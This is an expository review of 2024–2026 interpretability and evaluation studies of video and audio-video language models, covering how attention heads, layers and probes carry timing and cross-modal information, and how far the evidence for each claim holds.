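Blocking the last token from attending to the wrong letters raised the probability of the correct answer, so the options seem to compete.

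The reference may collect information only because it comes late in the prompt, where the mask lets it attend to the candidates and the question. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also point to the mask as a likely reason. If the same prompts began with the reference, its tokens couldn't depend on the candidates. The results are also less reliable for matching a picture to recordings, because the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 38%, 34% and 23% on three such tasks, where guessing would score 25%.

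### Why do the two studies disagree about depth?

Both studies find that information from the sound can reach the answer, and that blocking the sound hardly matters when the picture is enough. Selvakumar and colleagues find that the streams join in the deep layers, while Suharitdamrong and colleagues find that they join in the middle layers. In the second study, removing all sound and video tokens after layer 26 of 36, and most of the question after layer 29, changed accuracy on the WorldSense benchmark from 45.75% to 46.23%, or five more correct answers out of 1,047.

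Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent deep integration in the first study may reflect attention sinks. Sinks could explain high attention weights on the video in late layers, but they don't easily explain the knockout results. Blocking the picture there improved descriptions of the sound and worsened descriptions of the picture, whereas a general disturbance should have worsened both.

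The form of the answer is a more likely reason, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues also mention. Answering with a single letter requires one decision, which the question tokens can prepare in the middle layers. A description may need new details for every word, and Kim and colleagues found that open answers rely partly on information taken directly from the video. Since both studies used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, one experiment could decide between these explanations by removing all sound and video tokens at layer 26 and having the model describe the mismatched clips. If the descriptions stayed the same, they wouldn't depend on the late links.

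### What attention shares leave out

Jung and colleagues measured how the last token of VideoLLaMA2 divides its attention. On 200 samples from AVHBench, a benchmark for hallucinations about sound and video, 70% of the attention went to text, 17% to video and 13% to sound. They call attention "a direct measure of modality influence".

The attention shares don't support this reading. By the middle layers, the question tokens already contain information from the sound and the video, so part of the 70% is indirect access to both. Attention sinks and differences in the number of tokens distort the totals further. Averaging over layers also hides which layers the attention occurs in. If sound received 45% of the attention in six layers of a 36-layer model and none in the rest, its average would be 7.5%, the same as if it received 7.5% in every layer.

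The two 2026 studies show that attention weights can overstate or understate how much sound or picture affects the output. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, high attention to the video in the last layers had no effect on multiple-choice accuracy. When the same model wrote descriptions, attention to sound was 40% to 50% in the first layers and close to zero afterwards, yet blocking the sound did the most damage in the final layers.

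Attention to sound in some heads can still help predict whether an answer is correct. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) chose the 20 heads, out of 1,024 in Qwen2-Audio, whose attention to sound best predicted this. In the layers containing these heads, they measured how the model's vectors differed between the real recording and silence, then added that difference to the final vector. Accuracy on a test of sound understanding rose from 49.2% to 57.25%, compared with a gain of about 2 points when they chose the heads at random. An overall share of attention of 13% can't show whether such heads are affecting the answer.

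### Contrastive decoding

Jung and colleagues used their attention measurement as part of a remedy for hallucinations called contrastive decoding. It runs the model once with the full input and once with part of the input damaged, then moves the scores away from those of the damaged run:

score = (1 + α) × score with full input − α × score with damaged input

Suppose a clip shows a silent dog and the question is whether a dog is barking. With the sound included, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5. With the sound masked, the model relies more on the picture, and "yes" scores 2.4 and "no" scores 0.9. If α is 1, the new scores are 1.6 for "yes" and 2.1 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

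AVCD extends this to three kinds of input. It leaves the one with the most attention intact, which was text in all 200 samples, and masks the half of the sound and video tokens with the highest attention. It then combines up to four runs. With the setting used for AVHBench, α = 2.5 for both sound and video, the formula reduces to

score = 7 × full input + video masked + sound masked − 5 × both masked

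To save time, AVCD skips the extra runs when one candidate for the next word already has a high probability. The table compares AVCD with ordinary decoding and with an older contrastive method that adds noise to the input.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary | Noise added | AVCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2, AVHBench | 78.05 | 62.44 | 81.95 |
| VideoLLaMA2, MUSIC-AVQA | 81.30 | 77.66 | 81.58 |
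| video-SALMONN, AVHBench | 60.00 | 59.51 | 66.83 |
| video-SALMONN, MUSIC-AVQA | 48.50 | 41.57 | 49.73 |

AVCD's gains on MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, are small. Its gains on AVHBench are larger but may be based on few questions. All the published AVHBench accuracies are multiples of 1/205, which suggests a test of 205 questions. If so, AVCD gained 8 correct answers with VideoLLaMA2 and 14 with video-SALMONN. Jung and colleagues also chose α using 100 samples from each dataset, which may have favoured AVCD if those samples were part of the test.

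Measuring attention did not improve VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVHBench over always treating text as dominant. Both gave 81.95%, while treating the picture as dominant lowered accuracy to 75.12%.

AVCD's formula subtracts only the run with both sound and video masked, so it counteracts reliance on text and treats sound and picture alike. It therefore isn't aimed at the bias Selvakumar and colleagues describe. AVHBench is also a weak test of that bias. On its questions about sounds suggested by the picture, Selvakumar and colleagues report 75.6% accuracy with the video and 73.0% without it, so the picture hardly misled the models. Running AVCD on their mismatched clips, with a larger α for sound than for video, would be a more direct test.

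## Do a few attention heads carry the timing?

The knockouts described so far mostly cut links in all heads of a layer at once, so they can't show whether every head contributes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, and several 2026 studies examine whether a small group of them, or certain layers, process information about time. If only a few heads did, a researcher could trace how the model answers a question about the order of events using a handful of attention maps instead of hundreds.

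### Measuring how a head attends over time

Zhang and colleagues call a head temporal if it scores high enough on three measures, all based on its attention from a question token. The first is the share of attention that goes to the video. The other two use only that share and describe how it is divided among the frames. If pₜ is the fraction on frame t, the effective number of frames is

n = 1 / Σₜ pₜ²

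and the spread is

σ = √(Σₜ pₜ (τₜ − μ)²)

where τₜ runs from 0 for the first frame to 1 for the last, and μ is the average of τₜ weighted by pₜ. The table works both out for a clip of four frames.

| Attention on frames 1 to 4 | Effective number of frames | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 0.37 |

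The second and third heads both use two frames, but only the third connects the start of the clip with its end.

A head counts as temporal if it puts at least 10% of its attention on the video, has at least 2 effective frames and has a spread of at least 0.8. The spread threshold can't refer to the formula above, which never gives a value over 0.5. Zhang and colleagues mention calibrating by percentile, so 0.8 may be a percentile rank among heads, but anyone repeating the selection would have to guess what it means.

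The measures also don't detect order. A head that puts 0.7 of its attention on the first frame and 0.1 on each of the others gets the same values as one that puts 0.7 on the last frame instead. Attention sinks could also mislead the selection, since a head that attends to sinks in several frames could look temporal while passing on almost no information. The measures can therefore suggest candidate heads, but we need an intervention to show what those heads do.

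### Amplifying the selected heads

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the output of the selected heads by a constant and left their attention weights unchanged. They did this in one window of layers at a time and scored the models on TempCompass. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 16 and 32 frames per clip, calculated from the published scores.

| Layers | Qwen2.5-VL, 16 | Qwen2.5-VL, 32 | LLaVA-OneVision (video), 16 | LLaVA-OneVision (video), 32 | LLaVA-OneVision (image), 16 | LLaVA-OneVision (image), 32 |
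|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5–10 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 10–15 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 15–20 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 20–25 | +2.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 25–30 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent and concentrated in the mid-to-late layers. That description fits Qwen2.5-VL, but accuracy rose in only 12 of the 36 tests and fell in 16. The image-trained LLaVA-OneVision got worse in every test from layer 15 onwards.

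The best result is also small, a gain of 2.4 points. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions, so the gain would be 12 more correct answers. Because it is the largest of 36 results, it is likely to shrink if someone repeats the experiment. In a separate comparison of head types, the gain with 16 frames was only 1.6 points.

In that comparison's control, amplifying random heads lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, so the choice of heads seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues dropped one of the three criteria for selecting heads, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +0.2 points. This is odd, because dropping a criterion should only add heads. The original heads are still amplified, so the added ones must have cancelled the gain.

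Two published examples show why a corrected answer is weak evidence about timing. In one, the question is which way the camera moves around an aircraft carrier. The amplified model picks the right option, "counterclockwise", but its explanation is that the carrier is moving. In the other, the model correctly answers that an apple dries out at the same time as a wave appears. The apple and the wave are shown on a split screen, so a single frame could be enough to answer the question.

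Amplifying heads can't establish that the model normally depends on them. A better test would disable the same heads and compare the drop in performance with the drops from disabling many random sets of equal size from the same layers. Testing the heads on questions about colour or location would show whether they carry timing specifically or visual detail in general. If they carry order, amplifying them on reversed clips should push the model towards the opposite answer.

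### Late heads and earlier exchange

In the knockouts, frames exchanged information mainly in layers 6 to 15, while the gain here came from layers 20 to 25. Both results can hold if the model first relates the frames to one another and later uses what it found. The knockouts cut links between video tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues selected heads by their attention from text to video. In the jacket clip, the tokens of frame 20 could receive information about the sleeve's earlier position by layer 15, and a later head could help turn that information into an answer.

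The gain is harder to reconcile with the test in which Shi and colleagues removed the video from layers 20 to 28 of the same model and accuracy on TempCompass barely changed. The amplified heads may help through the text. A head can qualify with 90% of its attention on text, and amplification multiplies its whole output. By layer 20, the question tokens already hold much of the information from the frames, so the heads may be strengthening that information. Alternatively, a stronger signal from the video may help even though the model can do without the normal one. Since a head's output is a sum over tokens, a researcher could distinguish these explanations by amplifying only the part that comes from the video.

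### Heads that find the right moment

*MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (Du, Duan and colleagues, 2026) selects heads by the effect of removing them. The paper studies temporal grounding, in which a model reads a description of an event and gives its start and end times. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals, divided by the total time the two cover. In one clip, a woman organizes her earphones from 35 to 38 seconds. An answer of 35 to 42 seconds scores 3/7, or 0.43, while Qwen3-VL's own answer, 58 to 64 seconds, scores 0.

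Du and colleagues stopped the question tokens from attending to the video in one head at a time, and measured the average score on 500 labelled examples. For most heads this made almost no difference, but for a few it made a clear one. The five most important heads are spread over much of each model, in layers 15, 15, 18, 21 and 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layers 0, 14, 19, 20 and 28 of MiMo-VL-7B.

These heads do a different job from the ones Zhang and colleagues looked for. A head that marks an event in frames 7 and 8 of a 16-frame clip has 2 effective frames but a spread of only 0.03, so a test for wide spread would reject it. Finding an event also may not require comparing frames. Qwen3-VL receives written times alongside the frames, so a head could match "earphones" to the right frames and the model could then copy the nearby time. Knocking out the same heads on questions about objects would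 show whether they specialize in time or match words to pictures more generally.

Du and colleagues turn the attention of the five heads into a time interval. They first average it within each frame, then give more weight to words whose attention is concentrated in a few frames. For example, a word that attends equally to only two of eight frames gets 16 times the weight of one that attends equally to all eight. They then keep only the frames that get more attention than they would in a blank video, which reduces the effect of sinks. Finally, they join nearby peaks into one interval. If the model's first answer looks unreliable, they trim the video to this interval and ask the model again.

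The table shows the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B on the QVHighlights benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 59.4 |
| Interval from attention, used as the answer | 51.7 |
| Asked again, interval from the top 5 heads | 61.9 |
| Asked again, interval from heads ranked 6 to 10 | 60.6 |
| Asked again, interval from 5 random heads | 58.3 |
| Asked again, interval from all heads | 57.5 |

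The results for random heads and all heads are good evidence that a few heads carry an unusually clear cue. Cutting the video also gives the model more detail in each remaining frame, but this explains little of the gain, since the score was still 61.4 when the detail per frame was held constant.

### When the answer doesn't match the attention

Du and colleagues argue that models often locate the event while reading the question and lose track of it while writing the answer. In 25% of the QVHighlights examples, Qwen3-VL-8B gave an answer whose overlap with the event was below 0.3, even though the interval derived from its attention contained more than 95% of the event. In five combinations of three models and three benchmarks, the attention interval contained the event for 95% to 99% of these low-overlap answers.

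However, these intervals are long, covering 48% to 74% of the video on average, and 57% for Qwen3-VL-8B on QVHighlights. A randomly placed window of that length would fully contain an event lasting a tenth of the video about 52% of the time. Chance at that average length can't explain the 98% found there, but the intervals may cover almost the entire video in the very clips where the answer fails. A fair comparison would take each of those clips and randomly place a window as long as that clip's interval. Even then, an interval covering half a video shows only roughly when the event happens.

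A second experiment gives better evidence that the answer depends on attention while the model writes it. Du and colleagues kept the video and question the same but pushed the five heads' attention towards the interval during writing. The score rose from 59.4 to 60.9, which is 60% of the gain from asking again. Pushing attention towards a random interval would show how much of this gain comes from the cue itself.

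The attention is also wrong in some clips. In one, a small plastic bowl appears at two moments. The interval covers both, and the second answer is the wrong one. In another, the five heads put almost no attention on the event. An attention map that clearly highlights one moment may therefore highlight the wrong one.

### Suppressing and restoring whole layers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Adaptation*, studied layers instead of heads. They found that training a language model on pictures or video can make it worse at text-only questions about time. To recover the lost ability, they mixed the attention parameters of each layer with those from before that training:

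θ = (1 − α) θ_after + α θ_before

In some layers α is the share of the old parameters, and in the rest it is the share of the new ones. Each layer can go either way, so a model with 28 layers allows about 268 million patterns. An evolutionary search therefore tried up to 1,600 patterns for each value of α, using 177 questions about temporal reasoning and 55 about temporal perception to choose the best one.

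On the 177 questions used to select layers, LongVA-7B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 49.7%. On reasoning questions from LVBench, a benchmark of very long videos that wasn't used to choose the layers, it rose only from 45.3% to 46.8%. That would be three more correct answers if the set has 201 questions, which fits the published percentages. Qwen3-VL-4B gained more on the same LVBench questions, from 39.3% to 46.3%, but mixing the attention parameters of all layers gave 43.3%. More than half of its gain therefore didn't require choosing particular layers.

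Fu and colleagues then tested what the chosen layers do in the original, unmixed models. They multiplied these layers' attention output by a number between 0 and 1 and measured the relative loss on LVBench.

| Model and multiplier | Reasoning | All questions | Mean of the other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVA-7B, 0.4 | −35.1% | −16.8% | −2.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, 0 | −58.2% | −44.2% | −35.2% |

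The last column probably understates how much LongVA lost outside reasoning, so its result may be less specific to reasoning than it looks. The column is a plain mean over categories, so a gain in a small category can offset a loss in a large one. If the other questions had lost only 2.7% of their correct answers, reasoning questions would have to make up about 44% of all correct answers for the overall loss to be 16.8%. InternVL3 clearly got worse at the other skills too.

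Questions that need several steps may also be more sensitive to any disturbance. Fu and colleagues compared their chosen layers with random ones when mixing parameters, and suppression needs the same control. Suppression also weakens all attention in a layer, including attention between words. Because the starting point was a loss on text-only questions, the chosen layers may matter for reasoning about "before" and "after" in language. Suppressing only the attention that involves video tokens would separate this role from any role in using the frames.

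### Directions of change

Many heads could contribute to timing and still write their results into a small part of each token's vector. *SPOD* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a November 2026 conference, looks for such a part and tries to strengthen it. It argues that models hold evidence about time but suppress it when answering.

Lin and colleagues' method first uses layers 8 to 16 to find frames whose vectors closely resemble those of some frames and barely resemble those of others. It gives more weight to these frames and to frames that receive more attention from the question. In layer 22, it subtracts each frame's average vector from the next frame's and finds the four directions that account for most of these differences. It then takes four more directions from the text tokens, at right angles to the first four. Lin and colleagues call the first four directions temporal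 and the other four prior, meaning what the model would predict without using changes between frames. The method multiplies the temporal part of the final vector by 1.2 and the prior part by 0.5. For example, a vector with components of 3 in a temporal direction, 4 in a prior direction and 2 elsewhere would end up with components of 3.6, 2 and 2.

On VidHalluc, a benchmark for false statements about videos, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 64.2 to 73.5. The table shows how the two multipliers affected the model's score on putting scenes in order.

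| Temporal part | Prior part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 59.17 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 61.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 59.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 68.22 |

Strengthening the temporal part alone adds 2.5 points, and weakening the prior part alone adds 0.6. Doing both adds 9.1 points, nearly three times the sum of the separate gains, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the 72-billion-parameter version, the same score rises by only 1.7 points, while multiple-choice accuracy rises by 7.2.

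The evidence also doesn't fully support the names of the two parts. Reversing a list of frame vectors changes the sign of every difference, but the main directions of those differences stay the same if all frames have equal weight. These directions therefore show what changes in the clip but not which state came first. The frame vectors can still depend on order because of the causal mask. The prior part comes from text tokens, which already hold information from the video by layer 22, so weakening this part may remove evidence from the clip as well as expectations.

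Lin and colleagues tested random frames, which raised the score on scene order to 60.3, compared with 61.5 for frames chosen by their method. A more important control would replace the four temporal directions with four random ones or with directions from an unrelated video. VideoLLaMA2's score on misleading questions in another benchmark also rose from 46% to 86%. It would help to know how often the model answered "yes" before and after, because changing the vector that determines the next word could shift a general preference for one answer.

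### Few heads, certain layers or the whole model?

A few heads carry a clearer signal than the rest about when a described event happens, since five selected heads gave better time intervals than five random ones. But no study here shows that a few heads are enough to work out which of two events came first.

The evidence that certain layers carry the timing is stronger than the evidence for certain heads. In knockout experiments on several models, most of the exchange between frames happened in the first half of the layers, and the transfer to the text happened around the middle. Within those layers, the work may still be spread over many heads. To find out, one could cut the cross-frame links of individual heads in layers 6 to 15 on the action antonym questions, then cut the most important heads together, adding more each time. If cutting five heads caused most of the drop in accuracy seen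 when all were cut, a small group would be carrying the order. If accuracy fell gradually as more heads were cut, the work would probably be spread over many.

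## Does the model keep a long video coherent, and how can that be checked?

A model can locate an event correctly in one answer and contradict itself in the next. In a long video such lapses are easy to miss, since few users will rewatch an hour of footage to check. "Coherence" can be split into four properties that a researcher can test:

- A person or object keeps its identity from scene to scene.
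- Events keep their order.
- Answers to rephrased or reversed questions agree.
- A claim about a moment matches what the video shows at that moment.

A model's answers can be consistent but wrong. For example, a model that answers "0 to 10 seconds" to every question about time will give the same answer when a question is rephrased. Researchers therefore test models with both changes that should preserve the answer and changes that should alter it.

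| Check | What the researcher changes | What a coherent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The wording of the question | Gives the same time |
| Moving a segment | The event's place in the video | Gives the new time |
| Asking back | Asks whether the event happens at the time the model gave | Confirms it |
| Contradictory pair | One detail, such as "puts on" or "takes off" | Accepts one version and rejects the other |
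| Removing a segment | Cuts an action out of the video | Leaves it out of the description |
| Varying the depth | Inserts the same clip early, midway or late | Answers equally well everywhere |

### Asking twice and moving the event

*On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension* (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied the first four checks to ten models. Each model first gave the start and end of a described event, and the follow-up questions counted only if that interval overlapped well enough with the correct one. The table shows results for 707 events in videos of about 30 seconds. The first column is the percentage of events the model found, and the others show how often it remained consistent on the events it found.

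| Model | Event found | Rephrased | Moved | Asked back | Asked about details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 14.4 | 89.2 | 8.8 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| TimeChat | 30.5 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| VTimeLLM | 27.3 | 83.2 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.5 | 74.3 | 32.8 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 70.8 |

Guessing would score about 50% in the last two columns, because the questions include false statements as well as true ones. The three open models, all with 7 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when asked about their own answers, even though TimeChat and VTimeLLM were built to work with times.

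Video-ChatGPT's results show why one check isn't enough. Of these five models, it was the most consistent when the question was rephrased and the least consistent when the event was moved. A model that tends to give the same interval whatever the video shows would produce this pattern. Its few correct answers would be correct by chance, which moving the event would reveal.

GPT-4o may have been less consistent than Gemini on moved events partly because it received fewer frames. It received 10 per video, while Gemini received one per second, or about 30 per video in the first set. Videos in the second set last about two minutes, so GPT-4o's frames were 12 seconds apart. Compared with the first set, Gemini's consistency on moved events fell to 65.6% and GPT-4o's rose to 38.8%, so the two sets show no clear effect of video length. Neither set contains long videos, and all these models are old.

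Ordinary fine-tuning helped the models find events but did not reliably make them more consistent. Jung and colleagues got better results on both finding events and consistency when they also trained models to confirm true statements about an interval and correct false ones.

### Is attention to blame?

Li, Huang and colleagues looked for the cause inside TimeChat, using the same 30-second videos (*Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability*, 2025). They selected the heads with the most attention from text to video and measured what share of that attention fell within the event's correct interval. This share correlated with the model's consistency at 0.48, both for rephrased questions and for moved events. A linear relation of that strength accounts for about 23% of the variation in consistency.

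The length of the event could produce part of this correlation. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 30-second video, a 9-second event gets 30% of the attention and a 15-second event gets 50%. Longer events are also easier to overlap by chance. Dividing each event's share of the attention by its share of the video would remove the effect of length on attention. The consistency score is the product of two overlaps with the correct interval, so it measures accuracy as well as agreement.

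To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues replaced part of the heads' attention with attention spread evenly over the correct interval. They report that mild replacement improved the scores for original, rephrased and moved events. With full replacement, the share of attention on the event rose from 0.30 to 0.86. The average overlap rose only from 41.4% to 44.2% for moved events, and it fell from 65.8% to 63.2% for original events.

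Li and colleagues call the attention heads' failure to separate moments a primary cause of the inconsistency. But even when full replacement directed these heads to the right interval, the model still misplaced most of the moved events. The attention pattern seems to have some effect, but most of the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the model turns what it attends to into a time. Spreading attention evenly across the event may also discard useful detail, which would hide some of the benefit of attending to the right interval.

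### The same clip at ten depths

A model may also answer differently about identical pictures because of where they appear in a video. In *Video-LevelGauge*, Xia, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models for this position bias. They combined a short clip with nine other videos of the same type, making a video that averaged 7.2 minutes, and placed the clip at ten positions in turn. The model always received the same six frames of the clip, so a worse answer when the clip is in the middle can't be due to missing frames.

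They divided the accuracy at each position by the model's accuracy on the clip alone. The table shows the average of these ratios and the difference between the best and worst positions, both in percent.

| Model | Accuracy with the clip alone | Average ratio | Best minus worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2 | 89.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.7 | 92.2 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 70.0 | 90.7 | 6.3 |
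| LLaVA-Video-72B | 74.6 | 93.4 | 3.7 |
| LongVILA-1M, 7B | 59.8 | 81.6 | 11.5 |
| GLM-4.5V, with reasoning | 79.9 | 97.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 98.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy varied by about 8.5 percentage points depending on where the clip was placed among the other videos. Its average across positions was about 61%, 7 points lower than with the clip alone. GPT-4 scored 31.1% from the text of the questions alone. If that score is taken as the baseline, surrounding the clip with other videos removed about a fifth of the accuracy the clip added.

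The smallest differences in the last column may be noise. With 1,177 questions and an accuracy near 60%, ten independent measurements would typically differ by about 6 on this scale by chance. The test repeats the same questions at every position, which reduces the noise by an unknown amount. The 12.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is harder to explain by chance. That model did best near the start and end and worst in the middle, a pattern also seen in text models.

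This pattern can arise without any video tokens. When Xia and colleagues gave the text model Qwen3 written descriptions of the frames instead of the frames, it also did worst in the middle, with a difference of 11.2. They suggest that video-language models may inherit the bias from their language models.

Position bias generally grew with the length of the surrounding video. Video-XL2, LongVILA and LLaVA-OneVision favoured early clips in short contexts, did worst on clips in the middle as the context grew, and favoured clips close to the question in the longest contexts. LongVILA showed this bias despite being trained on long videos. Larger models were less affected by position, and bias was strongest when text was mixed in with the video.

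An attention pathway measured on one clip may therefore not hold when the same clip appears elsewhere in the video. Repeating a knockout with the clip at the start, middle and end of the video would separate the effect of content from the effect of position.

### Where people notice and models don't

The most varied set of checks comes from *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, a 2026 paper that tests 12 models and compares them with people. Its benchmark, REVEAL, has five parts. A model must:

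- name a camera movement;
- combine fragments of a scene spread over several frames;
- reject a false claim made by a self-described expert;
- report the order of steps in a rearranged cooking video;
- notice when a video breaks the normal course of events.

In the last part, the researchers shuffled frames, mixed in other scenes or cut out several seconds. For comparison, they made spatial changes such as inserting an object or shifting colours. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

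| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera movement | 98 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| False claim | 89.6 | 78.9 | 48.1 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Rearranged steps | 94.9 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 17.2 | Not given |
| Spatial anomaly | 93.0 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 19.3 | 32.5 | None |
| Temporal anomaly | 97.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | None |

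Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched people on spatial anomalies but found fewer than a third of the temporal ones, and no other model came close to its temporal score. Size did not help with temporal anomalies. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL found 56.2% of the spatial anomalies, far more than the 7-billion-parameter version did, but only 2.8% of the temporal ones, and Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters found 3.1%. The best models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

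The answers were free text, graded by GPT-4o-mini, so these scores partly depend on what a model reports as an anomaly. Ordinary films are full of cuts, and a model could detect a jump of several seconds without reporting it as one. The anomaly clips also came from Charades, which supplied Jung and colleagues' 30-second videos, so models can score low even when the video is short.

Removing a meaningful action from a video tests more directly whether a model reports what it was given. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose among four sequences of the remaining actions, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 82% for people and 25% for guessing. When it wrote its own summary, it avoided inventing the missing action in only 38% of cases, compared with 78% for people. Leaving a recipe's usual next step out of a summary is evidently harder than rejecting a listed sequence that includes it.

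The results of the false-claim test are harder to interpret. Ten of the eleven models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which could come from deference to the user or from a general habit of agreeing. The test used only false claims. Adding true ones, as in the contradictory pairs of Jung and colleagues, would separate the two explanations.

To test whether models combine frames, researchers replaced each frame with four copies, each showing a different 24 of its 128 vertical strips on a black background. People kept 97% of their originally correct answers to temporal questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 11%, as its accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, and GPT-5-nano kept 35%. The four copies together show only 75% of the original frame, and the viewer has to fill in the rest from neighbouring frames, so the paper's description of the information as redistributed rather than destroyed is only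 roughly true.

The masked frames are also unlike normal video, and the models received different numbers of frames. A second test deals with both problems by cutting a still image into quarters and showing them either one after another or together in a grid. Both models did far better with the grid. Gemini scored 40% on the sequence and 76% on the grid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%, and people scored 84% and 96%.

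### Never encoded, or encoded and then lost?

A model may answer wrongly about a visible event because it never built a usable representation of the event, or because it built one but based its answer on something else. The REVEAL paper tries to distinguish these cases with linear probes at several stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Stage | Camera movement (guessing: 25%) | Playback direction (guessing: 50%) |
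|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 39.3% | 73.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 32–37% | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 32–37% | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 34.2% | 53.0% |

Accuracy on camera movement stayed between 32% and 37% throughout the language model. The paper concludes that the model never encodes camera movement, whereas it encodes playback direction early and then overrides it with expectations about how events normally unfold. An intervention in the late layers therefore can't restore camera movement, because that information never entered the model.

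The probes only partly support this conclusion. At the encoder, REVEAL's direction probe received a summary of each moment in order, so it could compare the moments itself. Its 73.1% result therefore shows that the ordered sequence contains the direction, even if the encoder never relates the moments to one another. Han and colleagues' probe did no better than guessing on the same encoder, but it had no information about the order of the moments, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

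In the language model, REVEAL's probe read only the last video token. Its accuracy fell between layers 9 and 18, about where knockouts show information moving from the video to the question tokens in this model. The direction may have been overridden, or it may have moved to the question tokens while later layers stopped maintaining it in the video tokens. Running the same probe on the question tokens and the last input token would help distinguish these explanations.

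Some camera signal is present, since a score of 39.3% is 14 points above guessing. For the tests with masked frames, the evidence comes from the encoder's structure, which keeps frames separate. That separation can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-OneVision also has such an encoder and still answers questions about order.

The evidence on false claims and rearranged steps comes from attention weights and changes in the output. With a neutral prompt, replacing the real video with random noise changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output probabilities by 1.98, on the same kind of scale that Xue and colleagues used to compare forward and reversed clips. With a biased prompt, the change was only 0.10, so the wording had made the video almost irrelevant to the answer.

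REVEAL states several of these limits. It runs its internal tests only on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models and can't inspect the internals of Gemini or GPT-5-nano. It compares early and late probes in only two of its five parts. It describes its attention results as correlational and names attention knockout and activation patching as the missing tests. Most parts also lack a baseline without video, and the scores have no confidence intervals.

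### From 8 frames to 512

Tracing attention through a long video is harder than testing the model from outside, because the number of links between tokens grows with the square of the number of tokens. The table shows this growth at 144 tokens per frame, the number Kim and colleagues used. The last column assumes a model with 784 attention heads and two bytes per attention weight.

| Frames | Video tokens | Links within frames, per layer | Links across frames, per layer | Pairs of frames | Memory for all attention tables |
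|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,152 | 83,520 | 580,608 | 28 | 2.1 GB |
| 64 | 9,216 | 668,160 | 41,803,776 | 2,016 | 133 GB |
| 512 | 73,728 | 5,345,280 | 2,712,600,576 | 130,816 | 8.5 TB |

Going from 8 frames to 512 multiplies the number of links across frames by 4,672. A single attention map for the last token is still manageable, since its weights on 73,728 video tokens in all 784 heads take up only about 116 megabytes. Methods that follow information through every layer, such as rollout, need the full attention tables. Knockouts need little extra memory but many runs. Cutting the links between each pair of frames separately takes 28 runs for 8 frames and 130,816 for 512. At one second per run, the 512-frame video would take about 36 hours for one question and one window of layers.

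A researcher can cut groups of neighbouring frames instead, at the price of knowing less precisely when the relevant event took place.

### What the model never received

Developers avoid most of this growth by sampling fewer frames, merging neighbouring tokens or removing tokens that seem unimportant. Each method reduces the computation needed to run and trace the model, but it can also remove evidence, which then won't appear in any trace.

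With 32 evenly spaced frames, an hour-long video has one frame every 112 seconds. An event that lasts 20 seconds has about an 18% chance of appearing in at least one frame. If it falls between two frames, an attention map shows no attention at that time, just as it would if the model had received a frame of the event but given it no attention.

Merging and lower resolution lose detail more gradually. At two frames per second, a ten-minute video has 1,200 frames, which Qwen2-VL merges into 600 pairs. Under its limit of 16,384 video tokens, each pair gets about 27, or roughly a 5 by 5 grid. One token then covers about a fifth of the picture's width and two moments in time, so a bright spot on an attention map can't show which object or which of the two frames mattered. If a pruning method keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, a map of the remaining tokens will show high attention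 partly because of how the method selected them.

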